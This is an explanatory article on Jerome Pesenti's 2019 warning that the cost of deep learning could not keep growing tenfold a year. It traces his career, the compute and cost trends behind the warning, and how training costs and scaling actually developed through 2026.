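# Jerome Pesenti's 2019 warning that deep learning would "hit the wall"

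## Pesenti's role at Facebook and the growth of AI computing before 2019

Jerome Pesenti, a French computer scientist and entrepreneur, ran artificial intelligence at Facebook (now Meta) from January 2018 until 2022. In December 2019 he told the magazine Wired that the growth in spending behind AI progress could not last, and that deep learning would at some point "hit the wall". Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on data, and nearly all current AI uses it.

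Pesenti spoke as the head of AI at Facebook, one of the largest users of deep learning, and he had a budget to justify. The tenfold yearly growth he quoted matches the rate in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which measured the computing used for the best-known AI systems of the time.

### From web search to Facebook

Pesenti came to AI through mathematics and search engines. He studied at the École normale supérieure in Paris and finished a doctorate in mathematics in 2000, according to a biography published by the school. He then went to Pittsburgh as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Raul Valdes-Perez, a computer scientist there, wanted to make sense of two hundred search results on a single screen, and he handed the project to Pesenti. Their software sorted the top results into folders generated for each search. A query about George Lucas, for example, produced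 one folder for the Star Wars trilogy and another for a game. According to Carnegie Mellon, Pesenti was the one who pushed to turn the project into a company. The two founded Vivisimo in June 2000.

IBM agreed to buy Vivisimo in April 2012. Vivisimo then had more than 140 customers and about 120 employees, according to the announcement in KDnuggets' *IBM Advances Big Data Analytics with Acquisition of Vivisimo* (2012). Pesenti moved to Watson, the IBM system that had won the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. He told the journalist Grant Brunner that he ran the core algorithms and the platform IBM used to offer them to other firms as cloud services, and that five of his teams were working on deep learning.

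In Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*, a podcast interview he gave after leaving Meta, he said that Watson's Jeopardy! system had used no deep learning and very little machine learning. He also criticised IBM for taking on very large engagements in which "you may spend $10 billion to make $1 billion".

In September 2016 Pesenti left IBM to head the technology division of BenevolentAI, a British company that searches scientific papers and patient data for new drug treatments, as The Register's *IBM's AI guru leaps over to Brit biz benevolent.ai* (2016) reported. Facebook hired him from there sixteen months later.

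### Facebook's AI organisation

The job was new. Until January 2018, two AI groups reported separately to Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. One was Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the fundamental research laboratory that Yann LeCun founded in 2013. The other, Applied Machine Learning, put AI into products such as the News Feed. LeCun explained in Quartz's *Yann LeCun is stepping down as Facebook's head of AI research* that Schroepfer no longer had time to oversee both, and that someone had to cover AI across research, development and products. LeCun disliked the press coverage of the change. In a post quoted in City AM's *Facebook hires Jerome Pesenti, an expert from UK startup BenevolentAI*, he wrote that Pesenti was not replacing him and that FAIR kept its own management.

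Pesenti told the investor Matt Turck in a June 2020 interview, *Facebook as an AI company*, that his organisation had three parts: product work, software systems and research.

The product teams built the models that rank posts and advertisements and look for content that breaks Facebook's rules. Facebook had 30,000 human moderators and billions of items to check every day, so software did much of the flagging. Pesenti said deep learning was by then used in "pretty much" every Facebook product, and more machine-learning engineers worked outside his team than in it.

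The systems teams built PyTorch, a deep learning framework. A programmer describes a neural network in code, and the framework does the arithmetic to train it on whatever chips are available. A handful of FAIR researchers started the project, and Facebook announced it at the beginning of 2017. When Pesenti arrived a year later, the company had just decided to keep two frameworks, PyTorch and the more production-oriented Caffe2, with a common format called ONNX to move models between them. He told Weights & Biases that he considered this "a non-decision" and made the team choose one framework with support outside the company.

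At the time, only Google's TensorFlow had both a community and the reliability that products need. The team chose PyTorch anyway, because researchers preferred its more flexible design, and began making it ready for production. Version 1.0 came out at the end of 2018 with parts of Caffe2 built in, and Facebook spent the following years moving almost everything onto it. Much of that work went into efficiency. At Facebook's scale a slow operation uses a lot of machine time, so the team had to optimise each new kind of network soon after researchers started using it.

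The research part included FAIR and a separate applied research team. By December 2018 FAIR had laboratories in eight cities, according to Facebook's review of the group's first five years. One of FAIR's founding goals was to work toward systems with human-level intelligence, which Facebook (2019) expected to "take many more years of research".

By the time Pesenti left, his team had a few thousand people. He told Weights & Biases that the gains from better recommendation systems, above all in advertising, covered the team's budget several times over. He called it "kind of disappointing" that advertisements had been AI's most successful application.

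### Training, inference and the computing bill

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, and adds up the results for the next layer. The last layer produces an answer, such as the probability that the photograph contains a dog.

The parameters start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. During training, the software repeatedly compares the network's answer with the right one, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A training run is the whole process, from random parameters to a finished model, and its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Inference is running the finished model to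 get answers.

The two have very different cost structures, and a worked example from OpenAI makes it possible to compare them. ResNet, an image classifier from 2015, needs 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per image as inference does, because the software also has to go backward through the network to find the corrections. The training run used 1.2 million images and went through all of them 128 times:

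11.4 billion × 2 (a multiplication and an addition) × 3 × 1.2 million × 128 ≈ 10¹⁹ operations

That is as much arithmetic as classifying about 460 million images. This would be an enormous number for a university, but Facebook's Rosetta system read the text in more than a billion images and video frames every day. At that volume, a network of ResNet's size would take about half a day to use more computation for inference than for all of its training.

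So most of Facebook's machine-learning bill was for inference. Pesenti told Turck in 2020 that inference was still the company's most costly machine-learning work, since every post set off hundreds of different models. *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* (Park, Naumov and colleagues, 2018) had already described demand rising because Facebook kept finding new uses for the models and because better models tended to need more computing and memory. One family of image classifiers in the survey ranged from 8 billion multiply-and-add steps per image for a small version to 153 billion for the largest, about 19 times as many.

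Training was also growing. *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (2020), a paper from Facebook's engineers, records up to a sevenfold increase in the number of training jobs that ran across several machines. The most advanced single runs, at Facebook and elsewhere, had begun to cost millions of dollars each by the time Pesenti spoke to Turck. Nearly all the chips came from Nvidia, which made the problem worse. Pesenti admired the company's software but said its prices had at times felt "like a racket".

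### Why larger runs gave better models

Companies paid for larger runs because the results were unusually dependable. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, working at the Chinese company Baidu, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on progressively larger slices of data. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error on unseen examples fell along a power law:

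error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not change β. Managers could therefore forecast the gain from using more data and a model large enough to fit it, while gains from better designs depended on someone having a good idea.

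The gain was dependable but took a lot of data and compute. For translation, β was about −0.128, which means that doubling the data cut the error by only about 8 percent, and halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. The model would also have to grow. Hestness and colleagues estimated that the number of parameters needed rises at a rate somewhere between the square root of the data and direct proportion to it. Training compute is roughly proportional to data multiplied by model size, so halving the translation error would take at least 3,000 times the compute. Across the fields they tested, β ranged from −0.07 to −0.35, so the same improvement would take much less additional data and compute than translation in some fields and far more in others.

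Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook trained image networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), so they did not have to label the images by hand. They used 336 graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once) in 42 machines. Training one of their mid-sized networks took about 22 days, equivalent to about 20 years on a single GPU.

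After further training on ImageNet, the standard test for image recognition, their best network classified 85.4 percent of its images correctly, against 79.8 percent when they trained on ImageNet alone. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same amount of accuracy, and larger networks gained more from the same data. But between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images, the gains were smaller than this pattern predicted, even on tests where accuracy still had plenty of room to rise. Readers at Facebook could find in the paper both a case for scaling up and an early sign of diminishing returns.

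### OpenAI's count of training compute

In an analysis published on May 16, 2018, OpenAI estimated the compute used to train individual models. It reasoned that this number was more likely than the speed of one chip or the size of a data centre to track the power of the best systems. It included only results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate.

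OpenAI measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations in total. OpenAI counted operations directly where possible. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, roughly 300,000 times higher.

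OpenAI fitted a trend line through these systems that had compute at the top doubling every 3.4 months, which is growth of a little over 11 times a year (2^(12/3.4)). OpenAI rounded this to "roughly a factor of 10 each year". Pesenti used the same figure, telling Turck that the top models' size and hardware consumption tended to grow by 10 times a year.

The usual yardstick for progress in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That rate would have produced a 7-fold increase over the period OpenAI studied. In 2019 OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that the compute used for AI training had also doubled about every two years from the earliest neural networks until 2012. Growth sped up when researchers moved to GPUs and then began to use many of them at once. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight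 GPUs. Large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100, and after that new techniques let researchers use far more chips in a single run.

Chips that improve at the pace of Moore's law can supply only a small part of an elevenfold yearly increase in computing. If nothing else had changed, the cost of the largest run would have had to grow about eightfold every year. Specialised chips offset some of that growth, but OpenAI attributed most of the increase in computing to researchers who kept finding ways to spread one run over more chips and were willing to pay for it.

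OpenAI expected its compute estimates to be right within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size matter little in a 300,000-fold rise, since an error of three at one end would move the doubling time only to between 3.1 and 3.7 months. The choice of systems is a bigger worry. OpenAI included only 15, as *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) points out, and had picked them partly because they used a lot of compute. Some very important work used little. The Transformer, the network design that large language models later adopted, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in its 2017 paper, while OpenAI's rough estimate for an earlier translation system was 79.

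The end point, AlphaGo Zero, was also unusual. It used about 20 times as much compute as that translation system, the largest other run for which OpenAI published a calculation. When the researcher Lyzhov added seven later models to the data in 2021, he found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had grown tenfold each year, it would have used a thousand times as much. This suggests that the record for compute was already leveling off when Pesenti warned that it would have to, though starting from a run as extreme as AlphaGo Zero exaggerates the slowdown.

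OpenAI itself wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run, and therefore the growth. But it thought the trend could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive. It estimated that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Most neural-network computing also still went to inference, so companies could switch some of that hardware to training.

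## What Pesenti said in 2019 and what he meant

OpenAI thought training compute could keep growing at its recent pace for several more years, but Pesenti thought the large technology companies were already close to the most they could pay. He spoke about this in public at least three times between July 2019 and June 2020, and made a slightly different claim each time.

### The warning of July 2019

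Pesenti raised the problem in July 2019 at Transform, a conference run by the technology news site VentureBeat. VentureBeat (2019) quoted him as saying that the compute needed for powerful AI systems was "keeping me up at night". He said Facebook and Google were already reaching the limit of what they could afford for one experiment, by which he meant roughly a training run.

Pesenti did not say that progress would stop. Larger training runs still gave better results, and he expected companies to keep using more compute. But he expected them to add it more slowly, because they could not keep up with tenfold growth every year. He wanted better software and hardware to make up some of the difference.

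VentureBeat gave Pluribus as an example of a system that needed very little compute. The poker program, from FAIR and Carnegie Mellon, could take on world-class players and cost $150 in cloud computing to train. About two weeks later, Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, put the computing bill for OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 in the millions of dollars, roughly ten thousand times as much or more. Pluribus shows that a laboratory could still get a headline result on a tiny computing budget. The gap does not show that OpenAI wasted its money, because poker and Dota 2 are very different problems.

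### The Wired interview

Wired published its interview with Pesenti in early December 2019. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, he said the rate of progress was "not sustainable" because the cost of top experiments was going up tenfold each year. An experiment might cost seven figures (at least $1 million) at the time, he said, but it would not go to nine or ten figures (at least $100 million or $1 billion): "it's not possible, nobody can afford that."

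Pesenti said that at some point "we're going to hit the wall", and that in many ways the field already had. He said that not every area had reached the limit of scaling, but that in most places researchers now had to weigh costs against benefits and get the most out of the compute they had.

There are four separate claims here:

- The cost of top experiments cannot keep growing tenfold every year.
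- No experiment will cost $100 million or more, because nobody can afford it.
- In many ways, the field has already hit the wall.
- Researchers have to turn to efficiency.

These claims are separate. Someone can agree that tenfold growth has to end and still expect billion-dollar experiments. If costs only doubled each year, a $5 million experiment would cost $1 billion in less than eight years.

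### Why tenfold growth had to end

Suppose the largest experiment of 2019 cost $5 million, in the middle of Pesenti's seven-figure range. The table shows how tenfold growth would increase that cost. For comparison, Facebook (2020) reported 2019 revenue of $70.7 billion and research and development spending of $13.6 billion.

| Year | Cost of the largest experiment | Share of Facebook's 2019 R&D spending | Share of its 2019 revenue |
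|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $5 million | 0.04% | 0.007% |
| 2020 | $50 million | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 2021 | $500 million | 4% | 0.7% |
| 2022 | $5 billion | 37% | 7% |
| 2023 | $50 billion | 368% | 71% |

After four years, one experiment would cost most of the revenue of one of the world's richest companies. A year later, it would cost $500 billion. Pesenti was clearly right that costs could not keep growing like this for long.

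Pesenti spoke in July of tenfold growth in compute and in December of tenfold growth in cost. The two differ because computing gets cheaper, so the cost of the largest run rises more slowly than the compute it uses. Carey (2018) had already taken this into account in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. He assumed that the price of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Correcting a small error in his formula gives a range of about 1.05 to 1.3 years, or a six- to ninefold rise each year. The slower rise makes little difference to Pesenti's argument, since even at sixfold a year a $5 million experiment would pass $100 million in the second year and $1 billion in the third.

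Carey then estimated how long the trend could continue before it reached the most anyone could spend. He started from a rough cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the preparatory runs. He set the limit for a company at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year, and found that the trend would reach it in 3.5 to 4.5 years. He set the limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, comparable to the peak of the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that in 5 to 6 years. Even new chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement, would add only 3 to 4 years.

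Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a US House committee that he expected the growth to continue for five more years on existing kinds of hardware. Carey called this bold, because in his model companies would have dropped out by then. In January 2022 Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also concluded that such growth could not last long and that a slowdown might already have begun.

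Pesenti's claim that costs were still rising tenfold a year is less well supported. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final training run cost Google about $3 million in 2017. The chips would have cost an outside customer $35 million, and he assumed that Google paid about a tenth of the public price. Two years of tenfold growth from $3 million would give $300 million by the end of 2019, but Pesenti put the cost of top experiments in the seven figures. This fits the slowdown in the compute record, though, again, AlphaGo Zero was an outlier.

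### What "nobody can afford that" assumes

The forecast about nine and ten figures is much riskier than the forecast that tenfold growth must end, because it sets a limit of $100 million and, in effect, a date. Starting from $5 million, costs could rise tenfold once and stay under Pesenti's limit, but a second tenfold rise would exceed it. Carey thought a company could spend up to 200 times that limit.

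Taken literally, the claim was false when Pesenti made it. A $500 million experiment would have used less than 4 percent of either Facebook's 2019 research and development spending or its $15.65 billion in capital spending. A $5 billion experiment would have taken about a third of either, which would have been huge but possible. Facebook held $54.9 billion in cash and securities at the end of the year, after spending $4.2 billion on share buybacks in 2019 and $12.9 billion the year before.

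So the claim also needs the premise that an experiment of this size would not earn back its cost. Carey similarly treated his ceilings as upper bounds on what someone could spend, and noted that the growth might stop sooner if AI research turned out to be less economically useful than people expected.

There were good reasons to accept this premise in 2019. The power law that Hestness and colleagues found for translation implies that a hundredfold increase in training compute cuts the error by only about 25 to 32 percent. At constant prices, that increase would raise the cost of an experiment from $5 million to $500 million, and a translation service seems unlikely to earn an extra $495 million from the improvement. Some of the most expensive projects of the time were game-playing systems, which brought in publicity but little revenue. A laboratory also has to pay for preparatory and failed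 runs, so a program built around $500 million experiments would cost much more than $500 million.

But the value of an improvement depends on where a company uses it. Facebook earned $69.7 billion from advertising in 2019, so a model that raised this by 1 percent would have brought in about $700 million a year. Pesenti knew this side of the business well, as better recommendation systems were already earning several times what his team cost. Lower error can also make a new product possible, and a curve of error against compute doesn't show what that product would earn.

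At least one large company, Microsoft, was already betting on higher returns. On July 22, 2019, the same month as Pesenti's talk at Transform, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and said its own work "requires a lot of capital for computational power". OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its technology. Kahn reported that OpenAI suspected the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks) was to keep increasing the data in its experiments, which would need ever more servers. He also noted that Microsoft might get some of its money back as payments for its cloud service.

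Pesenti's argument depended on investors staying away from projects of this kind, and one of the richest had just put in $1 billion. The deal did not refute him, however, because the money was for a whole company's work rather than one experiment, and the investment did not show that the returns would come.

### How the press read him

Most coverage did not separate the budget problem from the state of the technology. Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019), published on December 5, reported that Pesenti had warned that AI was about to hit "a brick wall". It also quoted him as saying the field was "still progressing fast".

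Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* went further and concluded that AI "as we know it" might be reaching its ceiling. It combined the cost of experiments with Pesenti's remarks on bias and on how far AI remains from human intelligence, added another professor's warning of an AI bubble, and suggested quantum computing as the best chance of getting past the limit. Pesenti's point about cost was narrower. By Mic's account, he had told Wired that deep learning works best when researchers can scale it up, and the problem was the price of doing so.

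Mic also reported that Pesenti saw many uses for deep learning, including in mathematics and in understanding proteins. He was probably thinking of work by his own researchers. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained the kind of network used for translation to integrate formulas and solve differential equations. Neural networks had a reputation for being bad at exact symbolic work, but the two Facebook researchers found them "surprisingly good" at it. Pesenti later told Turck that the system did at least as well as an algorithm a hundred pages long, and that his team's protein models worked amazingly well. Neither remark suggests that he thought deep learning was running out of problems to solve.

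Analytics India Magazine's *Facebook's AI Head Is Wrong. No, We Will NOT Hit The Wall* disagreed with him but got his forecast backward. In its version, companies were spending seven figures on AI research, and this might rise to eight or nine, which many could not afford. Pesenti had said that the cost of a single experiment would not reach nine or ten figures.

The magazine argued mainly that researchers usually find a way around obstacles. It cited better AI chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Intel, Google's progress in quantum computing, and open-source software that lowers research costs. Cheaper computing would let a company do more with the same budget, but these developments don't show whether anyone would pay $500 million for an experiment. The magazine also accepted that rising costs would hold AI back.

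Becker's Hospital Review came closest to what he had said. It presented him as someone who found AI useful but did not want it overhyped, and quoted his remark that he did not need hype to justify his team's existence.

### "Just stating the obvious"

In June 2020, Turck asked Pesenti about the cost of the systems that made headlines by beating people at games. Pesenti brought up the wall himself. He said he had been "just stating the obvious", which was that growth of 10 times a year would not last forever. Every exponential trend has to stop somewhere, he said, or it would consume all the atoms in the universe.

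The atoms argument is a good defense of the claim that tenfold growth must end, but it supports very little else. It applies to any exponential growth, so it gives no reason to expect a limit at $100 million rather than $100 billion. Pesenti did not repeat the claim that nobody could afford a nine- or ten-figure experiment.

He still worried about cost, though. When Turck asked about bills in the millions, Pesenti replied that training runs on that scale were "not sustainable, including for companies like Facebook". That is hard to believe for a single run, since $5 million was 0.04 percent of Facebook's yearly research and development budget. He may have been thinking of many teams wanting such runs at once. A hundred runs a year at that price would have cost $500 million.

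This interview seems to be the strongest evidence against the claim that the field had already hit the wall. Pesenti now said that "scale works" and that the continuing gains had surprised him and many other experts. His example was BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 9 billion parameters, a size he said would have been hard to conceive of a few years earlier. Part of its improvement came from specialized training data rather than size. He was still pushing his team to find the next advance from scaling up.

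If "the wall" meant that larger models had stopped improving in most areas, he had contradicted himself within about six months. He more likely meant a limit on budgets, because the rest of his answer to Wired was about costs and getting more out of the available compute. Even then, "already" was premature. He told Turck that Facebook's own use of computing for machine learning was still growing exponentially. The case against very large experiments depended on knowing roughly how much improvement further scaling would bring, so his surprise also weakens that case.

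His call for efficiency made sense even if all of these forecasts were wrong. He told Turck that researchers, including his own, had concentrated on accuracy and now had to weigh it against the computing a model uses. Facebook was also building large clusters of GPUs and looking into dedicated chips. Most of its machine-learning spending went to inference, so a model that needed half the arithmetic would save money on every post, however large training runs became. Efficiency can also allow larger experiments, because a team that halves the compute needed to train a model can either save the money or train a larger model for the same amount.

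## Training costs and the gains from scaling, 2020 to 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute and cost behind AI models, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its uncertainty range is fourfold to sixfold, so Pesenti was right that tenfold growth would end. Six years of tenfold growth would have multiplied training compute by a million, but Epoch AI estimates the actual increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold.

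Training costs grew about 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than training compute, because chips improved. Since 2023, the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute.

It's less clear that growth slowed after Pesenti's warning. Epoch AI found that training compute for a wider range of models going back to 2010 grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, mostly because developers spent more. The tenfold rate came from the few record-breaking systems that OpenAI picked for its 2018 analysis. Training compute for most models had probably never grown that fast, and it kept growing at roughly its old pace for years after Pesenti spoke.

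### The first $100 million training run

Slower growth delays a $100 million run but does not prevent one. If costs start at $5 million, the time they take to reach a limit is:

years = log(limit ÷ $5 million) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The table uses this formula for four growth rates. The lowest, 2.4 times a year, is an older Epoch AI estimate for the cost of hardware and energy in final training runs since 2016.

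| Yearly growth in cost | Years to reach $100 million | Years to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3.5 times | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 times | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 2.4 times | 3.4 | 6.1 |

Even at the lowest rate, costs would pass $100 million by the middle of 2023.

A Stanford estimate cited by algeriatech.news puts the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $4 million to $5 million, within Pesenti's seven-figure range. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, the outlet gives a range of $78 million to $100 million and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as putting the cost at "more than $100 million". If Altman's figure is right, a training run passed Pesenti's limit a little over three years after the Wired interview.

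The date of the first nine-figure training run depends on which costs are counted, and Altman's figure comes without a breakdown. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, counting only hardware and energy. By July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. This implies that GPT-4 cost tens of millions by this narrower measure and that the first nine-figure run came later.

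The first training run to cost at least $100 million came by 2025 at the latest. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million to train. The estimate assumes 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, rented at about $2 an hour. A second method, which spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adds the cost of power, also gives $490 million. Their agreement is only weak support for the figure, because both methods rely on the same estimate of computing time, and xAI's public statements about that were vague. But the estimate would have to be almost five times too high for Grok 4 to have cost less than $100 million.

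The $490 million excludes salaries and the smaller runs that developers use to test a design. For models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost. At the same share, Grok 4 would have cost between $690 million and $960 million, not counting test runs. But staff costs don't rise in proportion to the size of a run, so their share was probably lower for Grok 4.

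No good public estimate puts the cost of a single training run at $1 billion or more. If costs had kept growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would have reached $1 billion about seven months later, in early 2026. Poleg's series shows no run that expensive by July, but the underlying database covers only some models. A company could have spent that much on a run without publishing enough information for anyone to estimate the cost.

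### Who paid, and why

The money came from AI developers, their investors, and the large technology companies that build data centres. By 2026, a training run like Grok 4's was a modest part of what the leading developers spent on computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A $490 million run would have used about 5 percent of that quarter's spending.

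Rising sales and new investment paid for this growth and, according to Epoch AI, let Anthropic and OpenAI add computing power faster than the world as a whole.

OpenAI's figures cast doubt on Pesenti's assumption that very large experiments would not earn back their cost. From August to December 2025, the company took in about $6 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4 billion on computing to serve its customers. The remaining $2 billion was about four times the cost of a training run like Grok 4's. But that money also had to cover salaries, other running costs and the development of new models, so the company may still have lost money overall.

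Meta, Pesenti's former employer, is also building on a scale that he had ruled out. Epoch AI expects its Hyperion data centre to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. If Meta used all of that capacity at the same efficiency as Grok 4's training run, it could repeat the run in less than three days.

The argument against endless tenfold growth also applies to fivefold growth. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had calculated that by around the mid-2030s, the hardware for one leading model could in theory cost more than the US economy produces in a year. "At some point you will hit the limits," he told Fortune (2024). He added that a model would have to be quite good to justify spending 1 percent of GDP on a single run. Pesenti had made much the same argument, but with a far lower limit.

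The supply of chips may slow growth earlier. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the compute in the largest runs. Developers can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may have a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, about what the world spent on computer hardware when OpenAI published its analysis in 2018. Epoch AI thinks speeding up production much further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

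### What GPT-3 showed about scaling

Pesenti also told Wired that in many ways the field had already hit the wall. GPT-3 was strong evidence against this if he meant that making models larger had stopped improving them. OpenAI published it in May 2020, a few weeks before Pesenti spoke to Turck. It had 175 billion parameters, about 19 times as many as BlenderBot, the Facebook chatbot whose size had impressed him.

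A few months earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's error in predicting unseen text falls along a power law as compute, data and parameters increase. GPT-3 showed that lower prediction error also made a model more useful. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Larger versions generally did this better than smaller ones.

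General language models changed the economics of a large training run because developers can spread the cost of one model over hundreds of uses, including some that nobody had in mind when training began. The case against a $500 million translation model depends on translation having to earn back the whole cost.

Meta soon trained a model of the same size, OPT-175B, and made it available to researchers. In December 2022 Pesenti, who had by then left the company, told Weights & Biases that scale was "working amazingly well". He had been in the field for more than 20 years and said he would not have guessed a year earlier that it would make this much progress.

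Pesenti was still worried about the cost. Just before he left Meta, the company had switched on one of the world's largest computing clusters for AI. He would not give the price but called it "staggeringly expensive". When the interviewer asked whether only a few organisations would be able to train such models, he agreed that this was concerning but said, "I'm not seeing how we can avoid this, given how well it works." In 2019 he had expected cost to stop companies from running much larger experiments, but three years later he expected them to pay because the results were so good.

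### The slowdown of 2023 to 2025

In November 2024, The Information and Reuters reported that larger pretraining runs were improving models less than developers had hoped, which was closer to the wall Pesenti had warned about. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text.

Figures OpenAI released two years later support these reports, at least for OpenAI. Its models hardly improved at predicting text between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger.

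The models still became much more capable, because developers put more work into training them after pretraining. One method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, such as mathematics questions with known answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI used this method to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

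*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, while o3, a reasoning model, had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, models without this kind of reasoning had improved 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models, the best score has risen 14 points a year.

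So AI kept progressing even though pretraining at OpenAI may have stalled for a while. The stall is weak evidence that larger runs had stopped working, because OpenAI may not have managed to do many of them. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before its recovery in early 2026.

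### The pretraining-loss data of 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the figures on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, as a shared gauge of progress and to help set safety standards.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

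loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean, a kind of average, of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to the list in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent.

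Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluation group METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

Don't Worry About the Vase lists several reasons for caution. The test measures only pretraining, and OpenAI acknowledged that the test used a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would make the newer models look worse than they are and could explain part of the flat stretch.

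Another limitation is that all the test text came from OpenAI's own code. A company that added more code to its training data could lower this loss without making its models much better at anything else. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he used the company's own data to show that its loss had also fallen over time.

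The reason OpenAI's loss began to fall so fast is less clear. The post by gw offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements it had saved up, and then used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. If so, the fast fall is partly a one-time catch-up and may not last.

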